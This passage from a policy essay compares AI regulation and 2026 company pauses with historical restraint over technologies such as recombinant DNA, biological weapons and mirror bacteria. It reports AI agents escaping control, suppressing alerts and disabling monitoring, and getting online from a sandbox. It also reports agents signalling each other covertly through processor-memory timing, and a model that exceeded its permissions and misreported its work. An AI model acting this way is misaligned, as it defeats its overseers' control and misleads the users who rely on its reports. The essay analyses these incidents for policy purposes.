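California and New York passed laws covering frontier developers in 2025, before the attack. California's took effect in January 2026 and requires developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. But when California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November, he relied on older laws against unfair competition and public nuisances. Bonta claims that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing and then refused to give details (Smalley 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). He wants penalties of $2,500 per violation, which would hardly affect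 a company of OpenAI's size unless a court counted a great many violations.

His other demands could matter more. He asked the court to order changes in how OpenAI does business and to make it give up any profits from the practices he calls risky, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI replied that it had published its findings and strengthened its safeguards, and that the suit singled it out for a problem every major developer had found.

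None of these responses was a new binding national rule, and none limited how fast a company could develop its next model, although OpenAI itself paused some training. Five months isn't long compared with the four earlier cases, since even the thalidomide law took 11 months. But Bonta points out in his complaint that OpenAI had been warning about AI-powered cyberattacks for almost ten years. The lag since those warnings began is already longer than the four years between Molina and Rowland's paper and the American ban on most aerosol uses of the gases.

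The conditions that shortened earlier delays between harm and response are only partly present in AI. The cause of the Hugging Face attack was clear because OpenAI had extensive records and admitted responsibility, but the public saw no injured people. Causes may become harder to establish. In October OpenAI disclosed that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. A few companies build the most capable models, just as a few made ozone-depleting gases, but the AI companies have no replacement product that would make a slowdown profitable. The well-funded campaign against AI rules more closely resembles the leaded-petrol case. No American agency has the power over new AI models that the Food and Drug Administration already had over new drugs in 1962.

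*Social Control of Technological Risks* gives some reason to expect some rules on AI to arrive before others, because governments have managed dangers that arise during research better than those from loosely defined technologies with many uses. The Hugging Face attack arose during research, in facilities that one company controlled, so a rule on how to isolate dangerous tests may be fairly easy to write and enforce. A rule on the pace of AI would probably be harder, because it would have to cover a technology with so many uses.

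### When the first large harm may be permanent

In all four earlier cases, people survived the harm and could learn from it, but stopping the cause didn't always end the damage quickly. Scientists expect the ozone layer over Antarctica to recover only around 2066, nearly eighty years after the Montreal Protocol. *Social Control of Technological Risks* acknowledges that letting regulation catch up later counts as success only if natural systems don't suddenly collapse or suffer irreversible damage first.

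Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI causes two serious accidents a year, and that each has a 5 per cent chance of being unrecoverable. If an effective rule takes one year to arrive, the chance of an unrecoverable accident before then is about 10 per cent. If it takes 13 years, as the Montreal Protocol did, the chance is 74 per cent. If it takes 35 years, as an effective steamboat law took to pass Congress, the chance is 97 per cent.

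This calculation assumes that the danger stays the same. It could fall without any new law if developers learn from smaller accidents, as happened with boilers. It could also rise as models become more capable. At the recent rate, Epoch's index would climb about 13 points in the 11 months that the thalidomide law took, which is nearly two-thirds of the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. A rule written in response to one accident might therefore apply to much more powerful systems by the time it took effect. Some people think an unrecoverable accident is very unlikely in any case. Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, puts the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe near zero, even after the attack on his company.

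Anyone who takes the possibility of an unrecoverable disaster seriously has to be willing to act on small accidents and uncertain warnings, and so to accept more false alarms. If the disaster would be 50 times as bad as a needless precaution, and the precaution would prevent it, acting is worthwhile whenever the chance of disaster is above 2 per cent. At that threshold, 49 out of 50 alarms would be false. Such a policy would be hard to defend in public, because people would see the harm from each needless delay but could rarely identify a disaster that a delay had prevented.

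## Technologies that were delayed or given up before they did harm

People have sometimes held back a technology because of a warning alone. In 1995 governments agreed to ban laser weapons designed to blind people, before any army had used one in battle. *Differential Technology Development* quotes the Red Cross as saying that this was the first time a weapon of military interest had been banned before its use in battle since 1868, when governments banned exploding bullets.

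Determinists expect societies to adopt any technology that offers a large, quick advantage. If societies have often passed up such technologies, competition leaves more room for choice than determinists think. Several researchers have therefore collected examples.

### Collecting the cases

Matthijs Maas has surveyed technologies that people delayed, gave up or never built. He counts about 160 candidate cases, many of which still need much more analysis. He rates how strong the restraint was in each case and how well it would transfer to advanced AI, and he calls these ratings subjective.

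In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), an essay on the survey, Maas defines restraint as a decision to hold back indefinitely from developing, or at least deploying, a technology. Some of his examples fit this definition well. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up "death dust", radioactive material for use as a weapon. The physicist Edward Teller planned a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but nobody built it. Governments abandoned most of the 31 to 38 national nuclear weapons programmes that reached serious consideration.

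Other technologies were delayed without anyone deciding to hold them back. People wove cloth for five thousand years before anyone introduced the flying shuttle in 1733, apparently because nobody had thought of it. English investors avoided mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them. Both cases count against the determinist claim that inventions appear soon after their prerequisites exist, but they are weak evidence about whether people can hold back on purpose.

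*Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) lists technologies that Grace guesses are valuable but that people have pursued much more slowly than they could have because of safety or ethical concerns. Her list includes nuclear power, fracking, human cloning, geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate) and much medical research. For example, she writes that the US Food and Drug Administration banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, though the bacterium kills 500,000 people a year worldwide.

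Grace also describes an unintended delay. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould affected bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, even though bacterial illnesses killed about 300,000 Americans in 1930. She concludes that people make real choices about technology, and that the economic forces they face are weaker than most people think.

AI Impacts, a research group that Grace co-founded, applies a stricter test. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for cases in which somebody could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but gave it up because it would have harmed others. This excludes anyone who dropped a technology purely out of self-interest. An AI developer faces the same choice when it would profit from a model whose dangers fall mostly on the public.

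In *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, AI Impacts reports that it has investigated three such cases: geoengineering, nuclear power and challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. It estimates that not using challenge trials during the covid pandemic cost $1 trillion to $10 trillion and led to between 100,000 and a million deaths.

### Missing cases and doubtful ones

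Maas thinks his survey probably undercounts restraint, because an abandoned project may leave no public record. People also remember proposed weapons that nobody built less than those that armies used. Even when a record survives, later readers may assume that a state gave up a weapon because it knew the weapon would never work, when the real reason was the weapon's dangers. Scholars also study the rise of technologies far more than their fall, which *Technologies in Decline* calls "innovation bias".

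It is also easy to overcount cases of restraint by including technologies that were merely expensive, unreliable or unwanted. Maas writes that electric cars had as large a share of the American market as petrol cars in the 1900s, then declined because buyers saw petrol cars as more masculine and wanted to go touring. Gietelink Oldenziel called this deeply implausible in an online comment on the essay. He suggested that batteries had been too weak, and noted that their average energy density rose about fivefold between 1990 and 2020 alone.

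The two explanations partly overlap, since early batteries couldn't provide the range that touring required. Batteries might also have improved sooner if buyers had cared more about exhaust fumes and so given carmakers a reason to invest in them. But even if so, nobody decided to hold electric cars back, so the case doesn't meet Maas's own definition.

Researchers disagree about what stopped weather control. The United States seeded clouds during the Vietnam War to make rain fall on enemy supply routes. Maas says treaties ended such programmes. According to Maastricht University's *Pulling the plug on a technology*, Zahar Koretsky found that a public outcry led the US government to stop funding large-scale cloud seeding, though small projects against drought survived. Sandberg points out that the technology was limited and unreliable, and that militarily useful weather control still doesn't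 exist. If those limits were the main reason the programmes ended, governments gave up very little when they banned military weather control in 1977.

A technology can also be worth much more to society than to whoever decides whether to use it. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* calls this the biggest reason to doubt that its three cases show strong resistance to temptation. Covid vaccines would have saved many lives if they had arrived two months earlier, but it isn't clear that Pfizer or Moderna would have earned much more, so the companies may have had little temptation to resist.

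Nobody knows how large either bias is, and the survey can't provide a success rate in any case, because Maas set out to collect examples of restraint, not every attempt at it. Suppose 40 of his 160 candidates are real cases of people holding back from something valuable. The success rate would be 80 per cent if people had tried 50 times, but only 10 per cent if they had tried 400 times. Sandberg does include failures, such as the worldwide effort to suppress recreational drugs, but he didn't choose his examples at random either.

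Still, one sound case proves that restraint is possible. Maas concludes that people have held back more often than one would expect from their rational interests, and more often than their contemporaries expected. He doesn't think this provides a reliable plan for AI.

### Five cases compared

The conditions under which people delayed or gave up a technology matter more for AI than the number of cases. The five cases below differ widely in what people gave up and in how easily others could detect cheating.

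| Technology | Value forgone | Who decided | Could others see cheating? | What rivals did | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Some months of research | Scientists, then funding agencies | Partly, through published results | Complied with the pause | Seven months, then years of strict rules |
| Biological weapons | Little for a nuclear power | Governments | Rarely | The Soviet Union cheated on a huge scale | Since 1972, with serious breaches |
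| Heritable genome editing | Little so far | Scientists, then governments | Usually only after a birth | One scientist in China went ahead | Since 2015, with one confirmed breach |
| Nuclear power | Billions of dollars a year and many lives | Governments, voters and power companies | Yes | Some countries kept building | Decades, but only in some countries |
| Mirror bacteria | Very little | Scientists and funders | Not easily | Nobody is known to be trying | Since December 2024 |

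### Recombinant DNA and biological weapons

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and copy it inside bacteria. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, had planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. He postponed the experiment after colleagues objected. In July 1974 he and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to stop certain experiments until they understood the risks.

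The pause lasted until February 1975, when about 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California. They agreed to resume most of the work under precautions that grew stricter with the risk, such as using bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory. They also agreed to keep postponing the most dangerous experiments. According to ORF Middle East, the conference's guidelines influenced the rules of the US National Institutes of Health and the biosafety levels that laboratories now use worldwide.

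Nobody is known to have broken the moratorium. It was fairly easy to keep because few laboratories had the necessary skills, nobody was selling a product yet, and everyone expected the pause to end. A scientist who ignored it would also have had trouble publishing the results or getting another grant.

The rules came under more strain once the technique promised profits and prizes. In 1977 researchers in San Francisco, who were competing with a Harvard team to copy the gene for insulin, used a DNA carrier that the National Institutes of Health had not yet certified. They destroyed what they had made and repeated the work with an approved carrier. The agency began relaxing its rules soon afterwards, as experience suggested that the dangers were smaller than scientists had feared. By 1983 American patients could buy insulin made by altered bacteria. Scientists thus lost very little by the moratorium,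 which gave them time to agree on precautions, but it isn't evidence that they would have given up a valuable industry.

Biological weapons had obvious military uses, but in 1969 President Richard Nixon ended the American programme to develop them without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same. The United States could stop alone because it had nuclear weapons. Germs act slowly and are hard to control in battle, and further American research might have shown poorer countries a cheap way to kill on a large scale. In terms of the earlier games, the United States did better by holding back whatever its rival did.

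The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention banned developing and stockpiling biological weapons but provided for no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its own programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, which Soviet officials blamed on tainted meat. Western governments had suspicions but learned how large the programme was only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted its existence in 1992.

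Despite its suspicions, the United States didn't restart its offensive programme. Nearly every country has now joined the convention, and no government openly claims to have biological weapons. Sandberg thinks a strong taboo has helped limit their spread, though he warns that the danger may be growing. The Soviet programme shows that a powerful state can break a treaty for many years if nobody can check. If biological weapons could have decided a war between the superpowers, the United States might have discovered the cheating too late.

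### Edited embryos and nuclear reactors

Heritable genome editing changes the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm, so that any child born from it can pass the change on. At an international summit in 2015, the organisers said it would be irresponsible to start pregnancies this way before researchers had resolved the safety problems and society broadly agreed. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to make them resistant to HIV. A third child was born the following year. Some of He's colleagues knew of his plans, but the authorities and the public learned of the experiment only after the twins were born.

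China sent He Jiankui to prison for three years and tightened its rules on genome editing. A government that saw the field as a race would have had reason to protect the scientist who had put his country ahead. Grace finds it notable that hardly any country pursues genetic changes to humans, even though these could make a country more competitive and no global treaty forbids them.

The temptation to edit human embryos has been weak so far. Any advantage to a country would be slow to appear, as with human cloning, and most parents who want to avoid passing on a genetic disease can have their embryos screened instead. Sandberg similarly attributes the success of bans on human cloning to very low demand. Demand for edited embryos may be rising, since American start-ups had begun raising money for research on them by 2025.

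AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) estimates that some countries that turned away from nuclear power lose billions or tens of billions of dollars a year, and thousands or tens of thousands of lives, as a result. Italians voted against nuclear power in a 1987 referendum, and Germany decided in 2011 to close its reactors. Both countries acted after accidents abroad, so they showed restraint before harm only in the sense that neither had suffered such a disaster itself. In the United States, by AI Impacts' account, safety oversight made plants ten times as expensive to build.

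The Carnegie Endowment notes that construction delays, cost overruns, and concerns about safety and waste repeatedly dashed American hopes for nuclear power. Power companies were already cancelling reactors before the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, because demand for electricity had grown more slowly than they expected. Nuclear power is therefore a partly doubtful example of a technology given up out of caution. Cost and caution can't be completely separated, though, since safety rules caused some of the delays and overruns.

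Limiting the use of a technology can also slow its development for decades, as happened with nuclear power. At first, each doubling of the world's nuclear capacity made new plants cheaper by a constant fraction. After about 1970, regulation and public opposition reduced the number of new plants and discouraged small experiments with design, so engineers had fewer chances to learn how to build cheaply and safely.

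Countries made different choices about nuclear power. France built a large fleet of reactors, while Italy shut its own down. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that wants more nuclear power, reports in *America's AI Future Rests on Nuclear Power* that more than 80 reactors are under construction worldwide and none in the United States. Because nuclear power has good substitutes, a country can stay out of the industry for decades without coming under a rival's control.

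### Mirror bacteria

Many molecules come in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like left and right gloves. Living things build their proteins almost entirely from left-handed parts and their DNA from right-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would do the opposite. Immune systems and many of the viruses that attack bacteria recognise their targets largely by molecular shape, so they might be unable to stop a mirror bacterium, which could spread through people, animals and crops.

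Scientists warned of the danger of mirror organisms in 1992, according to BBC Science Focus' *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, but public bodies in the United States, China and Europe later funded work towards creating them, some of it as recently as 2019. On 12 December 2024, 38 scientists called for a halt to this work and published a 299-page technical report, according to Zadeh's *The Doomsday Organism*. Some of them had been trying to create mirror life themselves. By April 2025, 96 experts from more than 20 countries had endorsed a call for rules to prevent its creation.

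The people who issued the warning believe that nobody is now trying to make mirror bacteria, according to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*. The news site ECOticias reports that a UNESCO committee has recommended a worldwide moratorium and that two foundations have refused to fund such work. Governments, however, have yet to set out any policy, according to RAND's *Principles for Communicating the Risks of Mirror Life*. In October 2026, The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* was still calling for global rules and for companies to screen orders for synthetic DNA. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) suggests starting with an international code of conduct and voluntary promises by scientists and funders, which could lead to laws.

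Scientists can accept this restraint and still keep most of what they want. Sebastian Oehm, who co-wrote the report, told BBC Science Focus that mirror molecules are very useful and not very dangerous, while the reverse is true of mirror bacteria. Drugs made from the molecules could last longer, because the body's enzymes can't easily break them down.

The hard part is deciding where research should stop between mirror molecules and mirror bacteria. Scientists disagree about whether anyone should build a mirror ribosome, which would assemble mirror proteins. It could make mirror molecules easier to manufacture, but a mirror cell would also need one. Oehm wants the limit set far enough from a living mirror bacterium that a small breach would not be a disaster.

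Some scientists doubt that mirror bacteria would be so dangerous. David Perrin, a biochemist at the University of British Columbia, points out that short mirror-image protein fragments have provoked strong immune responses in some animal studies, and that several common antibiotics should still work against them. If he is right, the halt was unnecessary, though researchers gave up little by stopping.

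*A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) recommends that the United States commit to never developing mirror life, even if it suspects others of doing so. This is reasonable advice because a country's own mirror bacterium wouldn't protect it from anyone else's. But the commitment hasn't been tested, because nobody has yet had to give up something they could build. Most experts think mirror life is ten to thirty years away.

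### How AI compares

Sandberg finds that bans tend to work when a technology needs large, expensive and visible facilities, when few people want it, and when one authority can decide on a ban and enforce it. They tend to fail when the opposite is true and the rewards for developing the technology are high. Training a frontier model does require enormous data centres, but the other conditions for a successful ban are mostly missing.

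The largest difference between AI and these earlier technologies is commercial value. The Asilomar scientists paused before they had anything to sell, and hardly anyone was waiting to buy an edited embryo or a mirror bacterium. Anthropic alone earns tens of billions of dollars a year. Maas observes that unilateral restraint was easier in the past when a technology took a long time to build, had an uncertain payoff and produced nothing profitable during development. AI developers can sell each model while they work on the next. A comment on *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia* argues that this also makes AI harder to regulate than nuclear power, because a company can train and deploy a system within a year and probably recover its costs within a few more.

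AI also has no division as clear as the one between useful molecules and dangerous organisms. Aguirre compares his proposed limit on computing power to humanity's decisions not to pursue human cloning, inherited genetic changes, eugenics and advanced biological weapons. Eugenics is a poor example of foresight, since governments sterilised hundreds of thousands of people before they gave it up. In the other cases, people could forgo the dangerous technology and keep nearly all the useful technologies related to it. With AI, the same general ability that makes a model better at programming can also make it better at breaking into computers.

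Grace replies that an AI system likely to destroy its makers would be worthless to them, however much money earlier systems had earned. Biologists who had worked towards mirror life gave it up once they reached the same conclusion about it. AI developers have not reached such an agreement, and they may not recognize that a more capable model is not worth having until someone has already built it.

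The military comparison is equally discouraging. The United States gave up biological weapons when it had a more reliable way to deter attack, but it has no obvious substitute for AI that finds flaws in an enemy's software. Most countries that considered building nuclear weapons stopped, even though the weapons had clear military value. Sandberg notes that political pressure did more than law to stop them. Many of these countries had a nuclear-armed ally that protected them or a powerful ally that pressed them to stop. The United States and the Soviet Union, which had no such protector, built tens of thousands of warheads.

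More encouragingly, only a few companies can train the most capable AI models, so fewer organisations would have to agree to hold back than in most branches of biology. Small communities can also enforce informal norms. AI Impacts describes how climate scientists avoided research on geoengineering for decades, until one prominent scientist broke the taboo in 2006 and the number of papers rose more than twentyfold within two years. The group doubts that such a taboo could work for AI, which already has a large body of research and many people who have built careers on it.

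A single breach may also have worse consequences. AI Impacts suggests that doubling the number of nuclear plants roughly doubles the danger, whereas one sufficiently powerful AI system might endanger everyone. If each capable party independently has a 95 per cent chance of holding back, the chance that all of them do is 77 per cent with five parties and 36 per cent with 20. A ban on the most dangerous AI might have to prevent every breach, which none of the bans Sandberg examined did.

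If most AI developers hold back and one doesn't, progress will probably still be slower than if all of them race, just as nuclear engineering advanced more slowly after many countries lost interest in it. Grace criticises treating any pressure as irresistible and any temporary delay as worthless. She says that pressure and the value of delay are both matters of degree.

However, the delay may get harder to maintain. Sytsma (2026) argues in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* that once a developer has demonstrated a capability, better hardware and algorithms make it cheaper for others to reproduce, so more and more parties have a reason to acquire it. If the cost of matching a billion-dollar model halved every year, it would be about $31 million after five years. At some point, the effort needed to keep others from acquiring the capability may exceed what governments can sustain. Restraint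 therefore requires the fewest parties to cooperate while only the leading developers can achieve a capability, which is also when they have the most to gain from going first.

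## What happened when AI companies slowed down on their own

Anthropic and OpenAI both held back several times in 2026, though they had as much to gain from going first as anyone. No law required the delays, and neither company had any assurance that its rivals would do the same. The delays are therefore direct evidence of how much freedom a single AI company has to set its own pace, but what they slowed varied widely.

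| What the company held back | How long | Reason given | What continued | Known cost | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: general release of Mythos | About four months | Its skill at finding software flaws | Sales of other models | Lost sales, amount unknown | That Mythos wasn't on general sale |
| OpenAI, August: some training of its newest models | Two weeks; the largest planned run waited until 28 August | Need for stronger controls | GPT-6 Astra launched on 3 September | Unknown | Very little |
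| Anthropic, August: riskier training tasks and outside security tests | Several weeks | Need for better safeguards after incidents in its own tests | Sales and other research | Unknown | Very little |
| OpenAI, September: training and testing of its most capable models | Probably 11 days at most | An agent got online during training | Sales of existing models | "Real", by OpenAI's account, but no figure | Some security flaws, which outside evaluators found |
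| OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Permanently; a successor came seven weeks later | It exceeded its permissions and misreported its work | Other GPT-6.1 models went on sale | Two rivals overtook GPT-6 Astra | That the model never went on sale |
| Anthropic, November: pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | Time for security and alignment | Sales of current models | Unknown | A disclosure to investors |
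| Anthropic, autumn: general release of new frontier models | Until its filters improve | Filters against misuse were too weak | Sales of current models | "Costly", but no figure | That launches stopped |
| Anthropic: use of each new frontier model in capabilities research | 14 days | To limit recursive self-improvement | Research with older models | None yet | Nothing without access to the company |

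The pauses in training are more likely than the withheld releases to have slowed the pace of AI development itself.

### The model that OpenAI scrapped

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Hale (2026), in *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries*, expected it to be late. Other accounts described a limited release, but that was of the previous model, GPT-6 Astra. Axios (2026) reports in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* that OpenAI slowed that model's release for extra safety tests, then offered it to selected organisations first.

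OpenAI never put GPT-6.1 Astra on sale. It announced in late September that it was holding the model back, then released GPT-6.2 Astra instead on 17 November, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). The rest of the GPT-6.1 family did go on sale. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) reports that Terra, one of the cheaper models, came out in October.

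OpenAI designed GPT-6.1 Astra to work more independently and to keep trying when it met an obstacle. In tests it sometimes went too far, according to the Hungarian news report *Túl veszélyesnek bizonyult az új ChatGPT-modell, az OpenAI inkább nem adja ki* (Origo, 2026). It tried to use a tool without proper permission and was more likely to mislead users about what it had done.

Those safety problems are also product defects. A law firm or bank wouldn't want to buy an agent that ignores its instructions and then gives a false account of its work. OpenAI might have scrapped the model even if it cared only about sales, so the decision is weaker evidence of sacrifice than it first appears. Origo adds that OpenAI may use the underlying model to train later ones, so it probably kept much of the progress.

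OpenAI lost ground while customers waited. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 beat GPT-6 Astra on some coding tests, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon overtook it on an index of general ability at a lower launch price, according to the Japanese report *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (Mynavi News, 2026). With GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI moved back ahead of Gemini on that index, 62 to 60, but scored below Fable's 65.

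The replacement may also help speed up the field. GPT-6.2 Astra is the first public model OpenAI has rated "high" for its ability to accelerate the development of new AI, according to InfoCity's Russian-language report *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026).

### OpenAI's pauses in training

In August, OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards for success. It stopped the part meant for products for two weeks. It also postponed its largest planned run until 28 August, according to its own *Path to Astra* (2026). Earlier that month, OpenAI had said publicly that it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached the "critical" level of hacking ability.

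OpenAI's Preparedness Framework calls for the company to stop developing a model at that level until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI wrote that rule and could have changed it, as it changed other parts of the framework in 2025. But with the rule in place, OpenAI's managers would have had to explain publicly why they were going ahead.

The September pause followed a new breach. An agent in training that was meant to have no internet access got online and reached another company's chatbot, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models, and restarted on 1 October. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the breach to 2 September. The Press Trust of India gives 20 September, which fits better because OpenAI announced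 the pause late in the month. If the later date is right, the pause lasted at most 11 days.

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI kept a few connections open to services for tasks such as recording results and checking passwords. It then had its own AI agents look for ways out, and they found weaknesses in almost all of these services. According to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, the agents also found a way to send each other messages by changing data in a processor's short-term memory and timing how long it took to load. OpenAI fixed the flaws it found and built an offline collection of web pages for models to practise on.

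These results partly support the claim that time is most useful once researchers have real systems to study. Nobody could have found the trick with the processor's memory by studying a chatbot from 2023. But OpenAI began looking for such weaknesses after the July attack, so it might have found most of them without stopping training. The pause mainly reduced the danger while OpenAI made repairs.

OpenAI's leaders later wrote in *People must remain in control of the future* that they had paused "at a real competitive cost". They gave no estimate, and Anthropic and Google released strong models that autumn anyway, so it's hard to tell how much ground OpenAI lost because of the pause. OpenAI also had reasons to stop that had little to do with its rivals' behaviour. Several states were investigating the company over the July attack, and its conduct would have been much harder to defend if another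 attack had happened during training.

### Anthropic's delay and Amodei's reasons

In August, Anthropic also suspended its riskier reinforcement-learning tasks for several weeks and halted security tests with outside organisations. It was responding to problems it already knew about, including cases in which its models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei explained why he now wanted the whole industry to slow down. He wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. The Hugging Face attack had also convinced him that a more capable group of agents with similar motives could be catastrophic. He feared that within six to 12 months such a group could use a network of hijacked computers to take over the internet and cause hundreds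 of billions of dollars in damage.

Amodei thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because nobody would have known how to use the time. He compared safety research on the models of that period to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can deceive people and cheat on tests, so researchers can study those problems directly. He believed an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

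In the second essay, on 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model from November to January, and would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied with its progress on safety by then. He said no incident had prompted the delay. He presented it as a first step towards rules he wanted Congress to impose on everyone, and as an example to other companies.

News reports often confused this delay with other delays described in the same essay. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) described the six weeks as a delay to the model's public release, but a model that hasn't begun pretraining is many months from release. Anthropic had separately paused the general release of other frontier models because its filters against misuse weren't good enough. It had also limited its own employees' use of one model while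 it improved its monitoring. That restriction could slow research without customers noticing.

Global News' *Anthropic looks to put 'speed limit' on AI improving itself, CEO says* reports that the delay helped Anthropic move staff to security work and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. That number is hard to interpret without knowing how serious the problems were. The transfers may matter more, because many of the employees came from the pretraining and reinforcement learning teams, so moving them reduces work on capabilities as well as increasing work on safety.

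### How much six weeks is worth

Amodei called a six-week delay "substantial" because American developers are seldom more than a few months apart, or more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. He is right relative to rivals' positions, since if "a few months" means three, Anthropic risked nearly half of a typical gap between American developers.

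Six weeks is much less substantial as time for safety research. It is 6 to 12 per cent of the extra year or two that Amodei said could greatly reduce the risk. It is also small compared with the recent acceleration. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. If the company made no progress for six weeks and kept up the new speed for the other 46, it would still advance 77 per cent further in the year than at the old speed. The real slowdown is smaller than a six-week halt, because Anthropic can keep improving its existing models and its methods before pretraining begins.

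Anthropic's shares closed 15.9 per cent higher on the day it announced the delay. Rumours may have contributed to the rise, along with purchases by index funds. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) mentions weekend rumours, which Anthropic hadn't confirmed, that the company had found new ways to defeat encryption. Even so, there was no large fall in the share price to warn other chief executives against a delay.

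### The 14-day wait

Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research on making future models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, for models with significantly greater capabilities.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds a 14-day wait absurdly short. He supposes that after six more generations of Claude, Anthropic could no longer stop AI. If each generation were delayed by 14 days, with no progress during the delays, humanity would gain 84 days. He had earlier compared Amodei's proposal to slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 50 while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. After reading the second essay, he thought slowing only to 85 would have been a more accurate comparison.

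Even his figure of 84 days may be too high, since Anthropic can continue its research with the previous model. Suppose a new model makes research a quarter faster than the old one. Anthropic would then lose only 2.8 days of progress by using the old model for 14 days, or about 17 days over six generations. With a 90-day wait, it would lose 18 days per generation.

The wait would matter more if AI began to improve itself very quickly. If each model needed only a week to produce its successor, six generations would take six weeks. A 14-day wait before each of those weeks would stretch that to 18 weeks, provided the older models contributed little during the waits. Amodei defends the short wait on similar grounds, saying that even a limited delay stops a new model from starting work on the next one immediately, and that Anthropic may lengthen it. The policy therefore slows today's research only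 a little, but would have a greater effect on the runaway process he fears. It is unclear whether three extra months would be enough to bring such a process under control.

### Whether rivals slowed down too

Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, the day before OpenAI resumed training, though it restricted access at first. Gemini 4 Carbon had followed by mid-November. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in the same month that Anthropic had meant to begin pretraining. Anthropic took advantage of OpenAI's lack of a new flagship, and Claude Fable 5.2 moved ahead.

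Meta delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat, but Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, suggested in September that the industry didn't need to slow down. The delay seems to have been a response to the model's own problems rather than to other companies slowing down.

OpenAI's leaders published their essay on superintelligence a few hours after Amodei's second one. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* finds some common ground between the two, since both would require developers to show better safeguards before passing certain levels of capability. But OpenAI's essay included no equivalent of Anthropic's six-week delay or 14-day wait. By early December, no rival had publicly slowed its training in response to Anthropic's slowdown.

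A few days is too short to judge Amodei's strategy of leading by example. After Anthropic published its first safety policy in September 2023, OpenAI took about three months to follow and Google DeepMind about eight. A delay is also harder to copy than a policy document, because a company that follows Anthropic's example loses time and may miss a chance to gain customers.

### Checking the delays, and who benefits from them

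Most of the evidence for these pauses comes from the companies themselves. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2026) in September that the temporary changes were a good first step, but that the field needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of improvised decisions. A developer has little reason to pause if it doesn't know whether its rivals have paused too.

Some of the evidence is stronger than a press release. Anyone can see that GPT-6.1 Astra isn't on sale. Anthropic disclosed the pretraining delay in its prospectus, and companies can be sued for misleading investors. Anthropic has also given METR, SecureBio and Accenture access to its work, although Mowshowitz doubts that a company with trade secrets will let evaluators see everything. An evaluator with good access could confirm that no large pretraining run began in November, but would find it much harder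 to establish that one would otherwise have begun then. If the chips or data weren't ready, Anthropic gave up less than six weeks, or possibly no time at all.

Critics can also point out that the companies kept selling AI throughout. Rojas (2026) notes in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the delay doesn't affect any current Claude model, and Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* lists recent updates to Mythos and Fable. This is a fair objection to headlines that described a general halt, but a weaker one to the delay itself, because Amodei asked for slower growth in capability, and selling an existing model makes the next one more capable only through the money it brings in.

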